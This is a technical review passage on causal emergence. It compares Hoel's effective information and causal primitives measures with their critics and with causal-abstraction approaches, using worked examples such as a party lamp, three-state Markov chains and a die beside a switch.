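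Most of the measures combine two quantities. *Sufficiency* is the probability that the effect follows the cause. *Necessity* is 1 minus the probability that the effect follows when the experimenter sets something other than the cause. For example, the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed that a cause must make its effect more likely than it would be otherwise. The corresponding measure is the probability of the effect after the cause minus its probability after anything else. Some of the measures are the same formula under different names. Under certain assumptions, three that Judea Pearl defined match those of Eells, the philosopher David Lewis and the psychologist Patricia Cheng.

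The main test system has 16 states in two groups of eight, and every step takes it from one group to the other. Each state has a main target in the opposite group and reaches the other states in that group less often. Comolatti and Hoel varied the noise by spreading the probability more evenly over the opposite group, and the overlap by giving several states the same main target. Neither change affects the coarse model, in which the two groups always alternate.

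Comolatti and Hoel calculated every measure with three intervention distributions. The first gives all states equal probability. The second uses the frequencies with which the system visits its states when left to run. The third, called "local", labels each state with four binary digits and sets only states whose labels differ from the present one in a few digits. They prefer local interventions because equal probabilities can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, if a friend forgets to water a plant and it dies, equal probabilities would make the Queen of England as much a cause of its death as the friend, because she didn't water it either.

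For each combination of measure and distribution, Comolatti and Hoel looked at a state's main transition, one of its less likely transitions, and the average over all transitions. Every measure showed a gain somewhere under each distribution. Gains were largest when the microscale was noisy and its effects overlapped. Without noise or overlap, the microscale usually scored higher than the macroscale. Most measures also showed gains in a small network of misfiring logic gates. The one exception they report is EI calculated from the system's own frequencies, which is ordinary mutual information and never showed a gain on average, though single transitions could.

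They reply that mutual information isn't usually regarded as a causal measure, and that observed frequencies can hide causes altogether. For instance, if every element in a ring copies its neighbour and all of them start in the same state, nothing ever changes, so an observer learns nothing about the copying. This is a fair criticism of passive observation, but it doesn't answer Aaronson, because an experimenter can match inputs while setting every state deliberately.

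The exception is also wider than their account suggests. With two groups of eight, giving each of the 16 states an equal share of the trials gives each group half of them. The inputs therefore match, and the data processing inequality again rules out an average gain in EI. The coarse model scores exactly 1 bit, while the detailed model scores between 1 and 4 bits, depending on noise and overlap. Comolatti and Hoel also ran a version with groups of 13 and three, where equal shares for the states no longer give the groups equal shares. They report that all the measures showed gains in that version.

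### Gains that do survive

The other measures can rise even when the inputs match. One example is the 16-state system at its noisiest, where every state leads to each of the eight states in the opposite group with probability 1/8. The scores below, which do not come from the paper, are for one possible transition with equal shares throughout.

| Measure | What it calculates | Detailed model | Coarse model |
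|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | Chance of the effect after the cause, minus its chance after anything else | 0.07 | 1 |
| Suppes | Chance of the effect after the cause, minus its overall chance | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Lewis | Eells's difference, divided by the chance of the effect after the cause | 0.53 | 1 |
| Effect information | Log₂ of the chance after the cause divided by the overall chance | 1 bit | 1 bit |

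Effect information, which EI averages over all transitions, doesn't change. Setting a state in one group doubles the chance of each state in the other group, from 1/16 to 1/8, and of that group as a whole, from 1/2 to 1. The measure named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes uses a difference instead of a ratio, so the rise from 1/2 to 1 is eight times as large on this measure as the rise from 1/16 to 1/8.

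Much of this gain arises because reaching any of eight states is easier than reaching one in particular. If the effect is the whole group in both cases, a single detailed state as the cause scores 0.5 on Suppes's measure, the same as the coarse cause.

Eells's measure still shows a gain after this correction. A detailed state leads to the opposite group with certainty, but so do seven of its 15 alternatives, so it scores 1 − 7/15, or 0.53. The coarse cause has only one alternative, which never leads there, so it scores 1. Similarly, a party lamp that is lit red will stay lit. It had to be lit for that, but it didn't have to be red, because green or blue would have done as well.

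This is the best evidence for Hoel's side, since it depends neither on mismatched inputs nor on an easier target. It supports a narrower claim than the original, namely that a coarse cause can be more necessary for an effect than any of the detailed states that realise it. A reductionist can accept this without conceding that the coarse model contains any extra information, because the detailed model shows which states are interchangeable.

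The survey's evidence is also weaker than the number of measures suggests. Many of the measures are built from the same two components, so their agreement counts for less than a dozen independent results would. The coarse model of the main test system also has no noise or overlap at any setting. Any measure that increases with the reliability and distinctness of effects will therefore be high for that model, and will tend to show a gain once the microscale is noisy enough.

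### What a system could transmit and what it does

Equal shares raise a further problem at any level, because it may be that nothing in the system ever sets its states that way. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) make this objection in *Causal Emergence*, using Hoel's comparison with communication channels. A channel's capacity is what a sender can transmit with the best choice of inputs, and a sender who chooses badly transmits less. Similarly, they argue, a peak in EI shows what a system could do if something drove it in the right way. Hoel's theory therefore describes *potential* causal emergence, and whether a system has *actual* causal emergence is an empirical question.

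Left alone, the eight-state chain never leaves the group it starts in. Within the group of seven, knowing the present state doesn't help predict the next. So once the chain is running, no information passes from one step to the next at either level. The coarse model's 1 bit appears only if something outside the chain keeps resetting it, choosing each group half the time.

In EI's defence, causal claims are often about potential. A fire alarm that has never gone off is still connected to its smoke detector, and a useful measure of causal strength should reflect that connection. Eberhardt and Lee's distinction is a stronger objection to the further claim that a system works at the scale with the highest EI. A system that nobody drives at that scale may never use the capacity that EI measures there.

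Hoel anticipated the objection in 2017, writing that nature may also intervene on a system with regular frequencies, some of which may give each macroscale state an equal share. Aaronson was unconvinced, because unknown interventions could produce many other distributions as well. Still, systems with equal shares at the macroscale are easy to construct. One is the lopsided system with groups of 13 and three, although Comolatti and Hoel don't use it to make this point. It alternates between its groups, so it spends half its time in each despite their unequal sizes. When the system is at its noisiest, the detailed model has an EI of 0.70 bits and the coarse model has 1 bit. When the system runs by itself, 1 bit passes from each step to the next, so the coarse model's EI is accurate and the detailed model's is too low.

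Hoel's answer can thus justify equal group shares for a particular system if measurements show that they fit what drives it. But the natural frequencies don't depend on how an observer describes the system, so the inputs match automatically. When the inputs follow the frequencies with which the lopsided system actually visits its 16 states, the detailed model also scores 1 bit.

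## Is the highest-scoring model a sound causal model?

A causal model is sound if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes. EI doesn't measure this, because it can be calculated for any transition table, true or false. For example, a false table in which the party lamp alternates between lit and dark every second has an EI of 1 bit, just like the true one. Hoel avoids such outright errors by calculating each coarse table from the detailed one. But the calculation averages over the detailed states in a group, and the average can be wrong for every one of them. Eberhardt and Lee base much of their criticism in *Causal Emergence* on this averaging.

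### Two ways to raise cholesterol

Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Suppose that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A diet that raises total cholesterol could then raise or lower the risk, depending on which kind it increases. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that trials of such diets reached contradictory conclusions about total cholesterol. Setting total cholesterol is an *ambiguous manipulation*, because its effect depends on the levels of LDL and HDL that make up the total.

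Hoel's equal-weight average gives every such manipulation a definite effect. Suppose ten extra units of LDL raise a patient's risk by two percentage points and ten extra units of HDL lower it by two. The average effect of raising total cholesterol by ten units is then zero, which is wrong both for a diet that raises LDL and for one that raises HDL.

Eberhardt and Lee see no justification for the equal weights. Someone who sets a thermostat to 80°F produces one particular arrangement of air molecules, not a blend of every arrangement with the right average energy. Some of those arrangements are so uneven that they would behave nothing like a warm room. If one detailed state kills a caged animal and another spares it, averaging them into one coarse state leaves the animal "half-dead". One could defend the average as an expression of an experimenter's uncertainty about which detailed state they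 have set. Even then, an experimenter who knows the system may have good reasons to prefer other weights, and different weights can favour different coarse models.

To find out how different two merged states can be, Eberhardt and Lee searched three-state systems by computer, varying each probability in steps of 0.1. Their main example is this one:

| Now | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
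| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full three-state model has an EI of 0.6787 bits. Merging states 1 and 2 raises it to 0.6788 bits, so maximising EI selects the two-state model. Yet state 1 usually returns to itself, while state 2 leads to state 1 almost as often as to itself. State 1 is also twice as likely as state 2 to lead to state 3.

That last difference makes the coarse model wrong even about its own two states. It gives a 15 per cent chance of leaving the group at each step, but the true chance is 20 per cent from state 1 and 10 per cent from state 2. The errors also build up. If the system is equally likely to start in state 1 or state 2, the coarse model gives it a 44 per cent chance of still being in the group after five steps. The detailed model gives 40 per cent. (These two forecasts are new calculations.)

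Eberhardt and Lee then change the first row to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and find that maximising EI no longer merges the two states. They present this as a sign that EI doesn't follow any intuitive idea of similarity. The result is worse than they suggest, because both states now have a 10 per cent chance of leaving the group, so the coarse model would be exactly right. It scores 0.758 bits, though, and the full model scores 0.761. Maximising EI therefore rejects this grouping when its predictions are correct, even though it selected the same grouping before the change, when they were wrong.

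Grouping states that behave differently is sometimes harmless. In Hoel's chain where seven states each have different transition probabilities, the first state never leads to the sixth or seventh, while the fourth leads to one of them three times in seven. Eberhardt and Lee call this group ambiguous too, but the ambiguity affects only which of the seven states comes next. All seven always lead back into the group, so the two-state model is right whichever of them the experimenter sets.

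Their penalty kick example supports this distinction. Predicting exactly where the ball will cross the line requires a precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only wants to know whether it will go left or right can use a much coarser one. They would therefore group causes and effects separately. Hoel uses one grouping for both, so maximising EI can keep two states apart even when they have identical effects.

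### One step or two

Another example from Eberhardt and Lee concerns time:

| Now | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose two analysts want a coarse model of what this system does over two steps. The first maximises EI for a single step, which merges states 1 and 2, and then runs the two-state model for two steps. The result has an EI of 0.0488 bits. The second works out the two-step probabilities first and then maximises EI, which merges no states and gives an EI of 0.0524 bits. The analysts end up with different models of the same system because they did the same two operations in a different order.

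According to Eberhardt and Lee, most transition matrices have this problem. They trace it to the equal-shares rule, which resets the system to an artificial mixture of states at whichever moment the analyst chooses as the start. A level that depends on how often someone takes measurements isn't a feature of the system alone.

The coarse model makes no false predictions here. States 1 and 2 both have a 50 per cent chance of leaving the group, and the first analyst's two-step table is exactly what the second analyst would get by merging those states. The analysts disagree only about which model to select. Hoel could answer that a system may have different best levels at different timescales, since his 2013 method already compares time steps as well as groupings. A claim about the level at which a system works would then have to include a timescale.

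### Ties

Two models can also share the highest EI. Some ties are unavoidable. In the first three-state example, changing the top row changes the highest-scoring model from one with two states to one with three, so the two must tie at some point in between. Eberhardt and Lee don't object to such ties, because one model is a coarser version of the other.

They are more concerned about groupings that cut across each other. Grouping five states into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} might score the same as grouping them into {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5}, which would give two unrelated descriptions of one system. They conjecture that such ties exist but haven't found one, even by numerical search. Near-ties would be almost as troublesome, since a small error in one measured probability could make an entirely different description score highest.

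### Two routes to one prediction

The alternative that Eberhardt and Lee favour belongs to work on *causal abstraction*, a relation between two causal models in which interventions on the coarse one match interventions on the detailed one. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2015) group detailed causes only when each possible effect has the same probability whichever of those causes is set. Setting a coarse cause then means setting any one of its detailed states, with no need to average over them.

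Rubenstein and colleagues state a more general condition. It compares two ways of predicting the result of an intervention, shown here with the party lamp:

1. Choose an intervention on the detailed model, such as setting the lamp to red.
2. Run the detailed model, then group the result. The next colour is random, but the lamp is certain to be lit.
3. Return to the start and translate the intervention instead. Setting the lamp to red counts as setting it to lit.
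4. Run the coarse model, in which lit always leads to lit.
5. Compare the two predictions. They must agree for every intervention that the models permit.

In symbols, let Pᵢ be the probabilities that the detailed model gives after intervention *i*. Let τ be the rule that groups states, and ω the rule that translates interventions. The condition is

τ(Pᵢ) = P′ω(i),

where P′ω(i) stands for the coarse model's probabilities after the translated intervention. When the two routes always agree, mathematicians say that they *commute*. The table applies the test to the party lamp and to the two three-state systems, with states 1 and 2 merged.

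| System | State set | Chance of staying in the group: run, then group | Chance of staying in the group: group, then run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party lamp | Red | 1 | 1 |
| First three-state system | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| First three-state system | 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Second three-state system | 1 or 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Hoel's best-known examples, two eight-state chains and two networks of AND gates, all pass. The networks pass because a pair of gates responds the same way to all three settings that count as "off". The cholesterol objection therefore doesn't affect the models that first supported causal emergence, but it does show that a model can have the highest EI and still fail.

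In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that Rubenstein and colleagues' condition is too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities for background factors or a convenient translation of the interventions can hide real differences between two models. They define a series of stricter conditions. In the one they expect to be most useful, *constructive abstraction*, a modeller sorts the detailed variables into separate sets and calculates each coarse variable from one set.

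Whether a coarse model passes still depends on which interventions are permitted. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. A model that records only each group's total vote can pass if experimenters control only the advertisements. If they can also change one person's vote, it is unclear which coarse intervention corresponds to that change. Exact agreement is also a demanding standard. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the approach to models that match only approximately, but someone must then decide how close the match has to be.

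### Ten systems with broken explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested how well different measures identify a sound high-level explanation. They assembled ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network, a small neural network and a 1970s computer processor. They then deliberately broke the explanations or the systems, for example by giving the gas law the wrong exponent or fixing one bit of a processor register at 0.

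The comparison covered more than thirty measures. Some test whether the explanation reproduces the system's outputs, some test how outputs respond to changes in inputs, some quantify information, and some compare the effects of interventions. On an error scale from 0 to 1, a good measure should give a valid explanation at most 0.10 and a broken explanation at least 0.15.

Méloux and colleagues also built six small tests with faults that ordinary observation would miss. In one, the explanation is that X affects Y only through M and that two other variables have no influence. In the broken version, Y also turns on whenever exactly one of those two variables is on, which nobody would notice without intervening on them.

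Only their own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, passed every test. It compares the two routes over many random interventions and also disturbs the variables the explanation leaves out. Without those disturbances, it missed two of the six faults. Measures that only check for ambiguous manipulations weren't enough, since a model can group states correctly and still have the wrong rule for what happens next.

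The evidence for testing omitted variables comes mainly from the six small tests, because most of the ten larger systems have no omitted variables to disturb. Méloux and colleagues also designed both the tests and the winning measure. Still, the general result fits the earlier theory well, since a measure that doesn't take interventions into account cannot detect a fault that appears only under intervention.

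The measures did not include EI. The closest was the *causal information bottleneck*, which balances how much a coarse variable compresses the system against how much information it carries about the output under intervention. It often gave high errors to valid explanations. That result doesn't apply to EI, because EI scores a single model without comparing it with anything. A more relevant experiment would be to find the model with the highest EI for each system, then use the causal abstraction error to check whether it is sound.

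### Many levels pass

The processor in this benchmark is a real version of the computer example often used to introduce emergence. Méloux and colleagues describe it in terms of its transistors, logic gates and instructions, and treat each coarser description as a valid abstraction of the more detailed ones. Causal abstraction therefore allows all three levels but gives no reason to prefer one.

This limitation is general. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model always counts as an exact transformation of itself, so the full microscale passes for every system. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that merging all states into one also passes, although the resulting model is uninformative. Six of the party lamp's 15 groupings pass: the full description, the three that merge two colours, the one that merges all three colours, and the one that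 merges all the states.

Whether a level passes can also depend on the conditions. In simulations by Méloux and colleagues, the ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02 in a thin gas. It failed almost completely when the gas was about nine times as dense, because it ignores the forces between particles.

One way to choose among the levels that pass is to fix an effect and take the coarsest description of the cause that leaves no ambiguity about that effect. Eberhardt and Lee connect this rule to the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect. For the lamp, the rule gives "lit" and "dark" without using EI, since red, green and blue all have the same effects.

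In Hoel's chain whose seven states have different transition probabilities, which states belong together depends on the effect being explained. All seven do if the effect is whether the chain stays in the group, but none do if it is exactly which state comes next. Eberhardt and Lee regard this dependence as an advantage, because it explains why sciences find causes at many scales. But a level that depends on which effect someone wants to explain isn't privileged in the strict sense.

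### Discarding inconsistent models

Hoel can use causal abstraction to exclude unsound models and a causal score to choose among the rest. This requires a *consistent coarse-graining*, in which running the coarse model gives the same outcome as running the detailed system and then grouping the results.

Klein and Hoel (2019), in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, introduced such a check before Eberhardt and Lee published their criticism. They compare where walkers moving at random along the links end up in the full network and in the coarse one. They measure the inconsistency between the two networks as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of walkers, summed over many steps.

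If a simple average gives an inconsistent result, Klein and Hoel can instead weight the coarse node's members by how often walkers enter them or by how often walkers occupy them in the long run. These weights come from the network itself, so they partly answer the complaint that equal weights are arbitrary. Klein and Hoel can also add a delay, which gives the coarse node a memory that the detailed network lacks.

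But the check can miss a faulty grouping because Klein and Hoel, to save computation, start their walkers only on ungrouped nodes. In the first three-state system, the only ungrouped state is state 3, and a walker that starts there never leaves. The detailed and coarse models then agree perfectly, so the faulty grouping passes.

Hoel closed this gap in *Causal Emergence 2.0* by testing whether the two levels are consistent. He starts a walker at every state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and discards the coarse model if the results differ at all. This rule rejects the first three-state grouping because 0.80 and 0.90 differ from 0.85. It therefore answers the objection about ambiguous manipulations whenever the ambiguity affects the coarse model's own predictions. However, probabilities estimated from real data will almost never match exactly, so researchers would need to allow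 some tolerance. Hoel also insists that consistency alone isn't causal emergence, since a consistent model may add nothing to the causal account.

The consistency rule doesn't remove order dependence, because the grouping in the second three-state system is already consistent. But the 2025 theory also replaces EI with effectiveness, under the name *causal primitives score* (CP), and this helps. The two-state model now scores higher over both one step (0.31 to 0.18) and two steps (0.049 to 0.033).

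This doesn't work for every system. Take two independent switches. At each step, the first turns on half the time if it is off and always turns off if it is on. The second keeps its position 77.5 per cent of the time. A model of either switch alone is a consistent coarse-graining of the pair. Over one step, the model of the first switch has a CP of 0.31 and the model of the second has 0.23. Over two steps, the first has 0.049 and the second has 0.067. The model of both switches scores between the two in both cases. So the highest-scoring level can depend on the time step even when every candidate is perfectly consistent.

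If several coarse models share the highest CP, Hoel chooses the one with the most states, but this doesn't break the tie if two of them have the same number. The 2025 theory also follows a single path from the microscale to a coarser model, merging more states at each step. Two groupings that cut across each other can't lie on the same path, and Hoel lists combining paths that contain such groupings as unfinished work.

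## Can several scales each add causal information?

Under the 2013 theory of causal emergence, researchers looked for the one scale with the highest EI. Hoel attributes this to habit in *I figured out how to engineer emergence* (2025), an essay for general readers. He, Albantakis and Tononi were also developing integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness in which one scale of a system always excludes the others, and he says they carried that assumption over unnecessarily. A computer seems to have several valid levels, yet only one could be selected using EI. This method could even exclude the microscale in favour of groups whose members behaved differently, a result Hoel now calls counterintuitive.

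In Hoel's revised theory, Causal Emergence 2.0, several scales can each add causal information. The microscale's score still counts, and a coarser scale adds any improvement over it. To compare scales this way, Hoel wanted a score with the same range at every scale, so he replaced EI with CP.

### Two versions of the score

CP comes in two versions. The first uses sufficiency, the chance of the effect after the cause, and necessity, which is 1 minus the chance of the effect after anything else. Hoel averages each over a system's transitions, giving likelier transitions more weight, then adds the averages and subtracts 1. He calls the two quantities "causal primitives" because most of the measures in *Consilience in Causation* combine them.

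The second version is what the earlier papers called effectiveness, which is determinism minus degeneracy. Both versions equal 1 when every state leads to a different successor, and 0 when every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Below, "CP" means the second version unless otherwise noted.

### Credit along a path

One path up from the party lamp's microscale first merges red with green, then adds blue. These scores are new calculations, with equal shares for the states of each model:

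| Model of the lamp | EI (bits) | CP | Gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue, dark | 0.81 | 0.41 | |
| Red-or-green, blue, dark | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Lit, dark | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

Hoel treats each gain as that scale's causal contribution, and the sum of the gains, here 0.59, as the system's degree of causal emergence. He takes the longest path to the consistent model with the highest CP so that he doesn't miss any intermediate scale.

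His first example has eight states. Four of them each lead to a different state with certainty, and the other four scatter among themselves. Merging the scattering states into one leaves five states and raises CP from 0.66 to 1. Further merging keeps CP at 1, so it adds no causal information.

The gains can be spread evenly or concentrated in one step, and *emergent complexity* measures the difference. If pᵢ is the share of the total gain that comes from step *i*, then

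emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The lamp's two steps supply 29 and 71 per cent of its gain, so its emergent complexity is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. Hoel compares two systems that each have eight states in two groups of four. In the first, the four states in each group are interchangeable. Its CP rises from 0.14 to 0.41, and 0.18 of that rise comes from the last step. Hoel calls such a system "top-heavy". Its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second system, one state in each group behaves differently from the other three, and the gains come earlier on the path.

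The preprint *Causal Emergence 2.0* gives the second system an emergent complexity of 2.07 bits. The version in *Patterns* gives 2.56 bits, although it describes the system in the same words. A path from eight states to two has at most six steps, so the maximum emergent complexity is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The figure of 2.56 therefore implies six almost equal gains.

### Credit across every grouping

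A single path leaves out most of a system's groupings. Jansma and Hoel extended the theory to all of them, which means 4,140 models for a system with eight states. They credit each grouping with the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP among the finer groupings that could lead to it. The microscale has nothing below it, so it gets credit for its whole CP. They call the groupings with positive credit the *emergent hierarchy*.

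Five of the party lamp's 15 groupings receive credit. The microscale gets 0.41, each of the three models that merge two colours gets 0.17, and the lit-or-dark model gets 0.42. The model that pairs red with dark and green with blue gets none, because its CP is only 0.08. The credits add up to 1.35, although no model can have a CP above 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that their credits don't generally add up to the maximum. Here, three interchangeable groupings each get full credit for the same improvement, so the credits can't be shares of one fixed amount of causation.

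Jansma and Hoel's small example has a source state, two states that form a cycle, and two sink states. Of the 52 ways to group these five states, five add causal information, including the microscale. The largest gain comes from grouping them into source, cycle and sinks, as most people would if they knew how the system worked. This counts in the method's favour, since it was given no information about the states' roles.

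They also grew networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. One setting controlled how strongly new nodes tended to attach to well-connected ones. Most of the causal contribution came from scales near the microscale when this tendency was weak, and from scales near the coarsest one when it was strong. A combined measure of complexity peaked close to the value that produces "scale-free" networks, in which a few nodes have a great many links. They tested five networks for each value of the setting and sampled possible groupings instead of checking them all.

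Unlike Hoel's single-path version, this method keeps coarse models that are inconsistent with the microscale. Jansma and Hoel report that checking for consistency made no significant difference, but they don't show the data. The check can make a difference, for example in Eberhardt and Lee's first three-state system. Merging two of its states gives a model that predicts the wrong chance of leaving the group from either state, yet the merge raises CP from 0.43 to 0.68. The method therefore attributes a gain of 0.25 to a faulty model.

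### Systems with one emergent scale

Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which only one grouping above the microscale adds causal information. One design has two separate rings of four states. At each step, the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 or moves to the next state in the same ring with probability 0.8. Merging only part of a ring lowers CP, but merging each ring into a single state raises it from 0.76 to 1.

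EI instead falls from 2.28 bits to 1. The detailed model predicts the next position correctly four times in five. The two-state model, which is the only emergent scale, records only which ring the system is in. Because the system moves around its ring and never changes rings, the two-state model leaves out all of its movement.

The design also fails for some rings. Jansma and Hoel say that a cycle has no intermediate scale at which its behaviour becomes simpler. But a system moving round a ring of four usually alternates between odd and even positions. In a seven-state system with one such ring and three states that never change, grouping the odd positions together and the even ones together raises CP from 0.85 to 0.88. Merging the whole ring then raises it to 1, so two scales earn credit. (This calculation is not in their paper.)

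### Bits divided by size

The two-ring result looks odd until one recalls that determinism and degeneracy are both entropies divided by log₂ n. If X is the present state and Y the next, subtracting one from the other gives, for any choice of inputs,

CP = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / log₂ n = I(X;Y) / log₂ n.

CP is therefore the mutual information between the present and next states, divided by the maximum possible for a model with *n* states. When all present states are equally probable, the numerator is EI. A coarse model can score higher than a finer one because it has more mutual information or because it has fewer states, which lowers the denominator.

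If both models describe the same trials, the data processing inequality rules out a gain in bits, so any rise in CP must come from the smaller divisor. A model with *m* states has a higher CP than one with *n* states whenever it keeps more than a fraction log₂ *m* / log₂ *n* of the information. For example, a two-state model of an eight-state system needs to keep more than a third.

Hoel's chain with seven scattering states shows how much of a gain this can explain. When the detailed states are weighted equally, both the detailed model and the two-state model have 0.54 bits. Dividing by log₂ 8 gives the detailed model a CP of 0.18, and dividing by log₂ 2 gives the two-state model a CP of 0.54. Weighting the two groups equally instead raises the two-state model to 1 bit and a CP of 1. Of the total rise of 0.82 in CP, the divisor accounts for 0.36 and the change in input weights for 0.46.

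### A die and a switch

Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die every second beside a light switch that nobody touches. Together, the die and switch have eight states in two closed blocks of four, one block for each position of the switch. The eight-state model and a model of the switch alone both have an EI of 1 bit, but CP rises from 1/3 in the first to 1 in the second. Hoel uses a different example with the same structure to argue that EI misses real cases of causal emergence.

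He then makes each state more and more likely to return to itself, until the state never changes. For the die, this means rolling it less often. The switch-only model stays the same throughout, and each position of the switch always gets half the trials, so the inputs match.

| When someone rolls the die | Detailed EI (bits) | Detailed CP | Switch-only EI (bits) | Switch-only CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
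| Every second | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.45 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Never | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel finds it sensible that the gain in CP shrinks as the detailed states become easier to tell apart. But the switch-only model still scores twice as high as the detailed model in the middle row, where it loses almost a third of the information, and scores the same in the last row, where it loses two-thirds.

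The top-heavy system has the same structure with a less reliable switch. If the switch flips by itself one time in seven, and the path merges states from the two groups in turn, the calculation reproduces Hoel's figures of 0.14, 0.18, 0.41 and 1.67. The system has 0.41 bits at both the microscale and the end of the path, and never more in between. Its whole gain in CP, and therefore its emergent complexity, comes from dividing the same information by the size of smaller and smaller models.

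### Is a higher ratio stronger causation?

In the preprint, Hoel wrote that apportioning makes the size term in EI unnecessary. In the published version he goes further and argues that the term is a hindrance, because a score that depends on the number of states can't track how causation changes from one scale to the next. On this view, a cause is strong if it reliably produces an effect that other causes don't. A light switch with two positions can meet that standard as well as a dial with 256, so it would be strange to call the switch a weaker cause because it has fewer settings.

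CP also depends on more than a model's size. Jansma and Hoel compare two three-state models of the same six-state system. The microscale has a CP of 0.63, a well-chosen grouping has 0.84, and a poor one has 0.13. Both coarse models have the same divisor, so the difference in their CP reflects how well each grouping fits the system. If the microscale has no noise or overlap, no coarse model, however small, can have a higher CP.

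These arguments show that CP is a useful measure of how cleanly a model's states lead to one another, but not that a coarse model with a higher CP adds causation to the system. When a system consists of independent parts, its CP is the average of the parts' CPs, weighted by log₂ of each part's number of states. The die has a CP of 0 and a weight of 2, and the switch has a CP of 1 and a weight of 1, so the pair has a CP of 1/3. Leaving out the die raises the score, as dropping a student's worst exam raises the average, without making the switch any more reliable.

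The average also depends on what the modeller puts into the microscale. Adding a second four-sided die to the table lowers the detailed CP from 1/3 to 1/5, while the switch's CP stays at 1. The added die therefore raises causal emergence from 0.67 to 0.80, although it affects nothing else in the model. Hoel can reply that the switch stands out more clearly against a noisier background. That is reasonable to measure, but it is a comparison between the switch and its surroundings.

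He also says that coarse scales may be reducible to the microscale, but that their gains in CP are "by definition not" reducible. The definition guarantees this because it counts as a gain only what the finer models lack. But anyone with the detailed table can calculate the switch's CP without first adopting the coarse model, and can see that the die contributes nothing to it.

In his essay, Hoel says that the new theory avoids the old dispute about intervention distributions, because gains appear even when the coarse inputs follow from the detailed ones. Gains do appear in that case, which meets Aaronson's demand for matched inputs but doesn't answer his wider complaint that the gain comes from normalisation. The 2013 theory normalised through the inputs, while the new theory, when inputs are matched, normalises through the divisor.

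### The version without logarithms

The sufficiency-and-necessity version doesn't divide by log₂ n, so it needs a separate check. For the die and switch, each detailed transition has a sufficiency of 1/4 and a necessity of 25/28, which gives a score of 1/7. The switch alone scores 1. In the chain with seven scattering states, the score also rises from 1/7 to 1, whether or not the inputs match.

This version is Eells's measure averaged over all transitions, so its gains again have two sources. If the cause is still a full state of the die and switch but the effect is only the switch's position, the score is 4/7. Half of the gain (3/7) comes from the easier target, and the other half from merging the causes.

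The half that comes from merging the causes supports Hoel's claim better than the logarithmic ratio does, but it also depends on how many alternatives the model lists. With a six-sided die, a detailed cause scores 6/11 instead of 4/7, although the die still has just as little to do with the switch.

This version of CP can also rise while information falls. When someone rolls the die half the time, the detailed description scores 0.36 and the switch still scores 1, although leaving out the die loses 0.45 bits. The two versions behave alike in this respect, which fits the preprint's simulations. Both versions' scores fell in similar ways when Hoel added noise and overlap to systems of eight and 100 states.

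Measures built from causal primitives can still rank models differently. For example, one model describes a switch that keeps its position four times in five, and another describes a pointer on a ring of four positions that is equally likely to stay put or move forward one place. The pointer model has a CP of 0.50 and the switch model 0.28, but a score based on sufficiency and necessity gives the pointer model 0.33 and the switch model 0.36. A theory based on causal primitives therefore still needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change how the levels rank.

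### From one level to a hierarchy

Causal Emergence 2.0 replaces the idea of a single real level with a privileged set of scales. Hoel compares a single scale to a flat slice through a solid object, and says that even the microscale usually fails to capture all of a system's causal workings. The theory keeps some of its original ambition, because most groupings add no causal information and the theory explains why. A set of scales also suits computers and brains better than a single level does.

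Hoel adds that researchers who want a single level can choose the model with the highest CP. They can also put the size term back and weigh it against CP, which recovers the 2013 theory as a special case. For the switch and the die that someone rolls half the time, the first method selects the two-state model. The second selects the full eight-state model, because the system is symmetric and no grouping can raise its EI.

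Both answers come from the same transition matrix and the same trials. The matrix determines how many bits each model has and how many states it needs to carry them, but not how many bits are worth giving up for a smaller model. In this example, the choice between the two levels depends on that tradeoff.

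## Do other measures pick out the same level?

EI and CP both compare models of one system at different scales. Other researchers define emergence by what cannot be predicted from a system's parts separately, by whether a coarse description works without the details, or by how close the system is to being reversible. Liu and Zhang warn that such criteria are not equivalent and can rank the same system differently. This can happen even in a very small system.

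A machine controls two lights, each on or off. Every second it tosses a fair coin, and on heads it flips both lights. Each light is therefore equally likely to be on or off next, whatever it was before. But the machine never changes whether the two lights match, so it preserves their *parity*, which is whether an even or odd number of them are on. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) opens with a general version of this system. The calculations below for the two lights are new.

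The full four-state model has an EI of 1 bit, since each state leads to two of the four with equal probability. A two-state model that records only whether the lights match also has an EI of 1 bit, so EI does not increase. But CP rises from 1/2 to 1, because the coarse model has the same EI with half as many states.

### Information that only the pair carries

Rosas and colleagues compare a system with its parts instead of with coarser models. Their tool is *partial information decomposition*, which splits the information that two sources give about a target into four amounts:

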